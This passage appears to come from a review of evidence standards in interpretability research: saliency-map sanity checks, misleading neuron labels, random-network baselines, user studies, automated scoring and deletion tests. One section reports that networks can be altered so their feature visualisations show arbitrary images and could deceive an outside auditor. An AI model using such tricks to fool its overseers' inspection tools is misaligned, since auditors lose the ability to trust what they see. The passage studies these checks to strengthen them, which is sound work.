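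By this measure, 53.5 per cent of the claims went beyond the evidence, most of them by one level. The share was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. But Joshi and colleagues ignored hedges, treating "may encode" as "encodes". They also counted "the circuit" as a claim that there is only one, when the authors may have meant the one they found. When they excused claims that went too far only through conventional wording of this kind, the share fell to 47 per cent. They warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

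### Evidence of usefulness

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76 per cent of papers claimed a concrete practical benefit. That seems high for a field that people often criticise as impractical, but the survey's question was broad. Its examples of benefits included debugging a model, improving its performance and finding misleading correlations, and a paper only had to claim a benefit to count.

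One critic, who judges interpretability research by its value to engineers, searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2021 for "interpretability" in the title and found four. In the critic's view, none had evaluated its method on anything of practical value. Searching by title helped the critic avoid hand-picking weak papers, but four papers are far too few to represent a field, and a reader with other priorities might have judged them differently.

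Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to judge research partly by the decisions it makes possible. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they report that for 21.8 per cent of submissions to a 2025 ICML workshop, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. This figure probably can't be generalised to other venues, because the Actionable Interpretability workshop (2025) had asked for practical applications, which gave authors a reason to emphasise them and reviewers a reason to look for them. A single reviewer's complaint was also enough for a submission to count, and the authors had no chance to reply.

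Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. They describe the respondents as researchers and practitioners, but about 70 per cent worked in academia. Fifteen said they had checked that the explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative metric and four had run a user study. Five had not checked but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, an assumption that can lead people to accept plausible but unfaithful explanations.

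Fifteen of the 34 survey respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. The explanations may really have helped, since even unfaithful ones can. But people who found them useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

### Has the evidence improved?

Nauta and colleagues provide the best evidence of change because they applied the same rules to every year. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly. User studies stayed at around 20 per cent. They also cite an older review by Nunes and Jannach, who found that only 21 per cent of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Comparing the two reviews suggests a larger improvement, but they covered studies from different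 venues.

Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22 per cent of papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues later found them in 11 per cent. These figures don't show that user studies have halved since 2020, because the choice of conferences could explain most of the difference. The earlier survey included conferences on computer vision, language and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to smaller samples from the 2025 meetings of CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, they found user studies in 19 and 20 per cent of papers.

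In Moshkovitz and colleagues' main sample, between 9 and 11 per cent of papers at each of the six meetings included a user study, and claims to have tested faithfulness showed no consistent trend. However, the share of papers mainly about mechanistic interpretability rose at all three conferences from one year to the next, including from 20 to 30 per cent at ICLR. Such a shift in topics can change the overall percentages even if researchers on each topic evaluate their work as before.

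### What the counts leave out

The conference surveys cover only accepted papers, so they can't show what reviewers rewarded. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355, or 27 per cent (ICLR, 2026).

Published papers alone cannot show whether submissions with user studies were accepted more often than those without, because that also depends on how many rejected submissions had one. For example, a conference might accept 270 of 1,000 interpretability submissions, with user studies in 30 of the accepted papers, or 11 per cent. If 60 of the 1,000 submissions had a user study, reviewers accepted half of those and about a quarter of the rest. If 200 had one, reviewers accepted 15 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest.

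Researchers could compare accepted and rejected papers, at least for ICLR, by using its public reviews. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) covers 5,527 accepted and rejected submissions from 2017 to 2020, with 16,853 reviews. In more recent ICLR reviews across all topics, Kargaran and colleagues found that the overall rating tracked the contribution score most closely, followed by the soundness score. For interpretability, someone would have to ask questions like those of Moshkovitz and colleagues about the rejected papers as well.

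A higher acceptance rate for papers with user studies would not prove that reviewers valued the studies, since authors who run them may also do better work in other respects. Some kinds of evidence may also be scarce among submissions. Srinivas helped organise a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on applications of explainable AI and was surprised by how few papers on applications were submitted.

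## When does a figure count as evidence?

Nauta and colleagues found that a third of papers introducing a new method supported it with only a few convincing examples. In interpretability, examples are often pictures. Much of the early work relied on three kinds of picture, and readers can easily infer more from each than it shows.

Readers infer from a saliency map that the network relied on the highlighted parts of the image, but they can't see what the map would look like for a different network or for the photographs the authors left out.

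A row of top-activating inputs, such as the nine dog photographs, does not show the neuron's weaker responses or the other neurons the researcher looked at before choosing this one.

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. For a dog neuron, the result might be a swirl of snouts and ears. The image shows only an extreme, which may not resemble any photograph, yet readers take it as a picture of what the neuron responds to in photographs. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of random static but whose "optimal" image could be a plain grey square.

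### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a network if destroying the network's learned weights leaves the map looking the same.

They replaced the weights with random numbers in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the top layer (the one nearest the output) and worked down until every layer was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. After each step, they redrew the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals.

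They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new images this network did no better than guessing, because it had learned no real connection between images and labels. If a method produced similar maps for this network and a normal one, the maps could not be explaining that connection.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result of randomising the weights |
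|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the score | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Map barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps | Map barely changes |
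| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients while scaling the image up from a blank one | Outline survives, but positive and negative values are scrambled |

A bird was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients map after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomised. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

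Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. The output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. The edges in a photograph of a dog include the dog's outline, so a reader who expects the network to use the dog will find the picture convincing even if the network used the lawn.

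"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shows how a gradient map can pick out edges even when the network's filter is random. Its example is a very simple network that slides one three-by-three filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter positions gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map.

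### What does failing the check mean?

Later papers accepted that a useful map must depend on the model, but they disputed what the check shows about particular methods. One objection concerned how researchers process the maps before comparing them. Integrated Gradients fails the check if they discard the signs of the values but passes otherwise.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images when saliency methods failed these checks. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it, and for the trained network this may be correct. They built tasks in which a correct map for the trained network would differ from a random network's map. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the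 label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the check.

This shows that Guided Backprop can depend on the model. It gives little reason to trust a published Guided Backprop map of an ordinary photograph, since a random network might have produced nearly the same picture. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, because both methods they tried passed the redesigned version.

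Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the check to rank methods. A common score rewards maps for being dissimilar before and after randomisation. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would get an excellent score, because two samples of noise are very dissimilar. Randomising a layer may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact, because many networks have connections that skip layers, and a faithful map should then change little. Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all.

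Some authors now run the weight-randomisation check on their own methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a new image classifier, reports that the classifier's maps changed considerably when its weights were randomised. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they are faithful.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied top-activating sentences in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the final layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, its top-activating sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Using any one of these collections alone would have produced a neat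 figure and a plausible label for the neuron.

The researchers tested how common this was by showing annotators sets of ten sentences and asking whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer), or sentences picked at random. The annotators did not know whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

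| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences seldom had one. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was not evidence that the neuron itself was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by BERT's placement of similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, which is why the pattern changes from one dataset to another.

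Some of BERT's neurons did track something consistent. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each common word appeared in each band. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands in all four datasets. That share is small but far larger than chance would produce. The researchers found these trends by using the whole range of activations, and would probably have missed them by looking only at the top ten sentences.

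### Feature visualisations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that their feature visualisations showed whatever the researchers wanted. They added a small classifier that could tell photographs from the synthetic images that appear during visualisation, which is easy because the two look so different. One altered neuron still responded to feathers in photographs, but a different neuron took over when the input was synthetic, so the visualisation showed a doughnut. The researchers could also make it show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

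A company could use this trick to deceive an outside auditor, but few researchers have to worry about sabotage. The more important experiment used an unaltered network. Geirhos and colleagues visualised neurons in the final layer, each of which stands for a known category, and compared how the earlier layers responded to each visualisation and to photographs of the same category. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same neurons as those photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the responses were about as dissimilar as those to photographs of two different categories. They became more similar only in the last third.

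Some difference between visualisations and photographs is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to colours and simple textures, since nobody expects the two to look alike. It is harder to excuse in the middle layers, where the neurons supposedly detect parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can learn almost nothing about a neuron's other responses from the inputs that activate it most and least, unless one already knows a great deal about the function it computes. For any neural network there is another with the same two extremes and very different behaviour in between. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so visualisations may still be informative about the networks people train. The researchers call them useful, but recommend them for exploring rather than for confirming a claim.

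### Dead salmon and untrained language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the randomisation check to many other methods. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

Its simplest example is a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews and looked for activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found many correlations, partly because they didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made, and about one in twenty comparisons will pass the usual significance threshold by chance. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

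Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the lucky correlations but does not explain the probe's success. A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, and words like "awful" give away the sentiment. The paper therefore compares each result with results from many untrained copies of the same network:

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of untrained copies)

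If the trained network beats all 20 untrained copies, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The researchers used 100 copies. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the untrained copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, but the test provides no evidence that training put it there.

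More broadly, the paper proposes treating interpretation as statistical inference. An explanation is a simplified model that researchers fit to data from the network, as an economist fits a line to price data. Researchers should state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They should then report how uncertain the result is and whether other explanations fit equally well.

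Sometimes several circuits reproduce the same behaviour. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly. An honest paper would report both circuits or include an experiment that distinguishes them. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the real network's output on, which the B-only circuit fails to predict. Forcing B on rules out the A-only circuit in the same way.

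### Neat features from random transformers

Many figures in recent papers show features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), typically with a feature's name above a list of the texts that activate it most. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to use the description to recognise which words activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

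These descriptions may be true. A feature in a random network may respond to a single word, because the network preserves differences between words. But a paper would be wrong to present that feature as a concept the model has learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

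*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and held some parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. One of the most successful versions let the features move a limited distance from their random starting points, so training still contributed something. Even so, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

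### Claims that an experiment could refute

Morcos and Leavitt argue that the field's main problem is a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses. An attractive figure makes this worse because it makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate. Morcos and Leavitt advise researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

They show how to strengthen a hypothesis in stages, which suit the dog neuron well. "Dog neurons are the foundation of the network's ability to recognise dogs" is too vague to test. "The network contains dog neurons" is testable but weak, since a neuron can respond to dogs without affecting anything. "Ablating the dog neuron will lower accuracy" is better because it predicts the result of an intervention. A strong version predicts that accuracy will fall on dogs in particular, and that ablating neurons that respond more selectively to dogs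 will lower it more. It also includes a rival hypothesis, such as that the network represents dogs by a combination of many neurons, and the result that would favour it.

The weaker claims can easily mislead. Morcos and Leavitt cite a language model's well-known "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a review was positive. When other researchers ablated it, the model still detected sentiment almost as well as before.

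### The case for looking without a hypothesis

Researchers can design a metric only for something they have already thought of, so some weaknesses in the field's evidence were first found by looking at examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered that neurons can change their meaning between datasets when they read the top sentences for neuron 221 and then read more from another source. Researchers browsing SAE features had also noticed that many respond to only one word. Heap and colleagues turned that observation into a measurement, which separated trained from random models where the standard scores had often failed.

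Strict standards can also exclude good work if they rest on a poor definition. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some patching experiments create "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) think a new field benefits from starting out free-form, but they write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that mechanistic interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting standards.

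Even the critics accept exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses, and Morcos and Leavitt call intuition an indispensable first step. An interesting figure can therefore be worth publishing without being evidence for its label. If the nine photographs gave the researcher the idea of a dog detector, they can't also confirm it. Distill's rule that authors must present conjecture as conjecture suits a paper built on such a figure.

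### What would make the nine photographs stronger evidence?

The researcher should first say how they chose the neuron. Both annotators in the BERT study saw a pattern in 14 per cent of the random sets, so someone who browsed 100 meaningless sets might find about 14 that looked meaningful. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete samples and reporting the cases that don't fit, to guard against cherry-picking. A researcher writing about one neuron could say how many others they inspected, and one writing about a method should show neurons picked at random.

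The figure should also show a random sample of photographs from every level of activation, not just the highest. Repeating this with photographs from another source would show whether the label depends on the dataset.

Finally, the figure needs a comparison, such as the top photographs for a random direction and for a neuron in an untrained copy of the network. People who don't know which set is which should judge whether each set shows a pattern. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several such comparisons require running the network only once, or not at all.

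Random comparisons and examples of weaker responses help detect different mistakes. A neuron that responds to fur could easily beat every random comparison, because the network did learn to detect fur. Only photographs of cats and bears among the weaker responses would show that the neuron's label is wrong.

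## What do user studies measure?

One of the simplest user studies asks people whether nine photographs share a pattern. Other studies ask participants to use an explanation in a task, and together these studies measure four different things.

User studies can most easily measure whether people like an explanation, such as whether they find it clear or say that it makes them trust the model. They can also measure simulatability, which is whether people can predict the model's output, such as whether a classifier will label a new photograph "dog". A study can also test whether people notice the model's errors, such as a wolf labelled "dog", or whether they make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

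*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* notes that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance, but that researchers have not agreed on a framework for choosing what to measure. Suh and colleagues found that many human evaluations did little more than ask "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Others asked people to compare the new method's explanation with a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

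### Reading a forced-choice result

Suppose a researcher shows people the nine dog photographs, then two new photographs, and asks which of the two activates the neuron more. The participants choose correctly 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the nine photographs seem to raise accuracy by 30 percentage points.

A second group sees only the two new photographs and gets 68 per cent right. Perhaps one photograph often shows an animal and the other an empty street, and people guess that a neuron is more likely to respond to the animal. Compared with this group, the explanation raises accuracy by 12 points, to 80 per cent, rather than by the 30 points measured against random guessing. In a small study, even the 12-point difference could be luck. If each group had 50 people answering one question each, the difference would have a standard error of almost 9 points. With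 500 people in each group, the standard error would be under 3 points.

A score well below 50 per cent suggests that the explanation misled participants, because people who had learned nothing from it would be right about half the time.

### Predicting what activates a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a very similar experiment on an image classifier. The experiment used feature maps, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Ten participants saw either feature visualisations or photographs that strongly or weakly activated a feature map, then chose between two new photographs.

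Participants did little better than chance without reference images. They got 82 per cent right with feature visualisations and 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people got 91 per cent right with photographs and 72 per cent with feature visualisations. Experts did no better than lay people.

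Because published visualisations are often hand-picked, the researchers also compared feature maps chosen for their clarity with randomly chosen ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked ones, but the difference was not significant. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The nine dog photographs are therefore probably a better guide to the neuron than a synthetic image of snouts. But Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do at best, so they took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of activation. With such different photographs, a participant who mistook a fur neuron for a dog neuron would seldom have answered incorrectly.

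### Does seeing inside a model help people use it?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested prediction, error detection and decisions together. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up a price from features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either could or could not see how much each feature counted. In the first two experiments, another group had no model.

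In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see inside the two-feature model were the best at predicting what prices it would give. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, even though they would have done better on average by copying the model.

To test error detection, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see this rule corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

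People with a model made better estimates than the no-model group on ordinary flats, but worse ones on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

In the third experiment, participants guessed every price before they saw the model. The researchers then calculated how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| / |model's prediction − first guess|

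Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million scores 0.5. Again, people gave the transparent two-feature model no more weight than the opaque eight-feature one, but this time transparency did not make them worse at correcting errors. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the layout was unusual, and the harm from transparency essentially disappeared.

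These participants were lay people using one very simple model, so the results may not apply to engineers or doctors. But they saw a complete and exactly faithful explanation, which nobody can yet produce for a large neural network, and it still did not improve their decisions.

### When do saliency maps help?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people to learn how image classifiers behave. Participants studied a few images with the classifier's outputs, and most also saw saliency maps made by one of six methods. They then predicted the classifier's output on new images, without maps. If the new images had come with maps, a method could have scored perfectly by revealing the classifier's output.

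One comparison group saw no maps. Another saw maps that marked visually striking areas without using the classifier, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention. The researchers scored each method by its utility:

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

| Task | No maps | Irrelevant maps | Best saliency method | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
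| Wolf or husky | 62% | 59% | 82% (GradCAM) | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% (Gradient) | 1.00 |

The wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and a map can show this at a glance. The maps did not help with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which part of the image mattered but not which feature of that part the classifier used. Knowing that the ears mattered does not help someone who cannot tell whether the classifier used their shape or width. This explanation fits all three tasks, but three tasks are limited evidence for it.

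The best method for one task was not always good for another. Gradient maps were among the least useful methods for the wolf task but among the most useful for the leaf task. Utility also had little relation to a common faithfulness score, so neither measure can replace the other.

### A study with known answers

Researchers often cannot tell whether participants have identified the right reason for an output. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this problem by generating pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs. They made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal, and left background and posture unrelated to it. After training a classifier, they changed one attribute at a time to see which ones affected its output.

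Participants judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. In the first of two preregistered studies, 50 people used a simple grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's output. Of the 43 whose answers the researchers kept, 86 per cent were right about the legs but only 49 per cent were right about colour, which left room for a better explanation to improve accuracy.

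The second study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. It compared the grid with two more advanced methods, counterfactuals and concepts. Counterfactuals are series of pictures altered step by step to change the classifier's output. Concepts are groups of pictures with highlighted regions that the network represents similarly.

| Correct answers | Counterfactuals | Grid | Concepts |
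|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Background | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Block shape | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Posture | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| Overall | 85% | 81% | 32% |

Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would outperform the grid, but the overall difference was not significant. Participants shown concepts did much worse than guessing. Many participants expected the highlights to cover a relevant attribute completely and consistently, but the highlights did not.

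Counterfactuals helped people recognise that legs and colour mattered, but the altered pictures also contained faint changes in background colour, which led some people to think that the background mattered too. The overall figures do not show this trade-off. The researchers had not preregistered these comparisons by attribute, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

Deciding which answers were right took some judgement, even with artificial pictures. Changing the block shape reversed the classifier's decision in 3.9 per cent of cases, and bending the animal's body did so in 3.6 per cent. Of the two, only shape counted as relevant, because it pushed the output in a consistent direction.

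### Confidence without understanding

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools on a model that predicted income, to see whether they would notice six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four participants questioned the jump. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

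Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them charts relabelled so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but rated the explanations about equally reasonable and were no less willing to deploy it. For each type of chart, fewer than 6 per cent of respondents could accurately describe what its scores meant.

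Satisfaction and performance can differ because a person can be satisfied with an explanation without checking it. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, and some used the charts to explain away suspicious results instead of investigating them. Ratings still carry some information, since people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But a reviewer should not accept ratings as evidence that an explanation helps people find faults.

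### Why machine learning venues see few of these studies

Most interpretability papers do not include a user study, and paying participants is not always the main obstacle. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method costs about $50 per task. Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000 in total and estimate that comparing a single method with their grid would cost £1,400.

Designing the study can take much longer. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilot studies, made tutorial videos, and replaced 145 people in the second study who withdrew, ran out of time, skipped a video or failed the comprehension questions. Authors can often compute another metric while a conference reviews their paper, but few could design and run a new experiment on people in that time. Experts are also harder to recruit than lay people. Suh and colleagues found papers that tested only two or three experts,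 and others that used students in place of the doctors or pilots who were supposed to benefit.

Many institutions also require ethics approval. Colin and colleagues needed approval from their university, but Sixt and colleagues' organisation did not require it for online studies.

As Kaur and colleagues point out, these studies require knowledge of both human–computer interaction and the mathematics of machine learning. Reviewers need both too, but machine learning conferences mostly recruit people who know only the mathematics. Kaur and colleagues published their study at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference, as did Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021.

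### Do user studies favour simple explanations?

A common objection to user studies is that they favor explanations people find easy to use. Participants would do better with "the network looks for dogs," which may be wrong, than with a complete list of the network's weights, which is perfectly faithful but unusable. If venues rewarded success in user studies, researchers might simplify their explanations until they were false.

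Colin and colleagues reply that their test penalises both simple but false rules and true rules that people cannot understand. In either case, people will make wrong predictions on new images.

This is a good answer for studies of prediction, but not for those that only ask people's opinions. Whether it holds also depends on the test images. If every dog in the test stands on grass and nothing else does, "it looks for grass" will predict the classifier's output as well as "it looks for dogs". For the wolves and foxes, Colin and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by choosing images so that the classifier was wrong about half of them, which meant participants could not succeed just by naming the animal.

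The reply also covers only the model's outputs. An experiment that tests how well people predict those outputs cannot distinguish between networks that reach the same outputs in different ways.

### Language models in place of people

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many to test on people. Researchers therefore often use one language model to describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another to make predictions about new texts from that description. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes several ways to score the predictions.

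In simulation, the scoring model estimates the feature's activation on every token (a word or part of a word) from 1 to 10, and researchers compare the estimates with the real activations. Detection takes less compute, because the model only judges whether each text activates the feature. The detection score is the probability that the model ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the model rates two activating texts 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-activating texts 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for a score of 0.75. Another method hides some tokens within activating texts and has the model judge whether each hidden token is likely to activate the feature.

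All of these scores measure simulatability with a language model as the participant. A high score does not show that a person could use the description. The choice of texts can also make a vague description look precise. If a feature responds to dogs and the non-activating texts are all about tax law, the description "animals" will score as well as "dogs".

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* claims in its subtitle that "Pipeline Choices Dominate Autointerpretability Score Variance". If so, a reviewer can learn little by comparing scores from two papers that used different scoring models or selected their texts differently. Heap and colleagues' tests on random networks also showed that a high score doesn't mean the model learned the feature.

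There is little evidence from other tasks on whether language models judge as people do. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared automated and human ratings of interpretive answers like those used in qualitative research. The two sets of ratings put the models that wrote the answers in a roughly similar order (a correlation of 0.60), but this could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.28). The ratings also differed by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. Researchers who rely on automated scores could give people the same descriptions and texts for a random sample of features and report how often their judgments match the scoring model's.

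## Can a faithfulness score replace the missing answer?

A researcher can also test an explanation without human or machine participants. They alter the parts of the input or network that the explanation picks out, or everything except those parts, and measure how the output changes to get a faithfulness score. More than half of recent interpretability papers at the main conferences claim to test faithfulness, most often with scores of this kind.

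### Deleting the important pixels

The usual test for a saliency map is deletion. The researcher greys out the 10 per cent of pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the network again, and repeats this with larger shares. If the map highlights the pixels that mattered, the network's score for a label such as "dog" should fall quickly.

But the network never saw photographs full of grey holes during training, so its score may fall because the picture is strange, whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5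 per cent. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and most of the original fall came from the strangeness of the images.

Their alternative, remove and retrain (ROAR), adds this training step to the test. For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They compared each method with a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

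They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. When they deleted features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began to delete the informative features.

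Gradient maps, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients did no better than the random ranking on three photo datasets, and usually did worse. All three had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, also failed to beat the random ranking. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

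This is strong evidence that an ordinary deletion test can reward a useless map, but weaker evidence that the failing maps were unfaithful, because the retrained network is not the one they were meant to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn, and the map correctly marks the lawn. If the researcher deletes the lawns and trains a new network, it can learn to recognise the dogs themselves. Accuracy then barely falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect, and recommend testing several levels of deletion. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR tests which features matter to a model's accuracy, not which mattered to a specific prediction.

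ROAR may also favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), GradCAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps brought its score to a similar level. One likely reason is that ROAR removes whole patches when the map is smooth, but when the map is speckled it leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can guess the missing ones.

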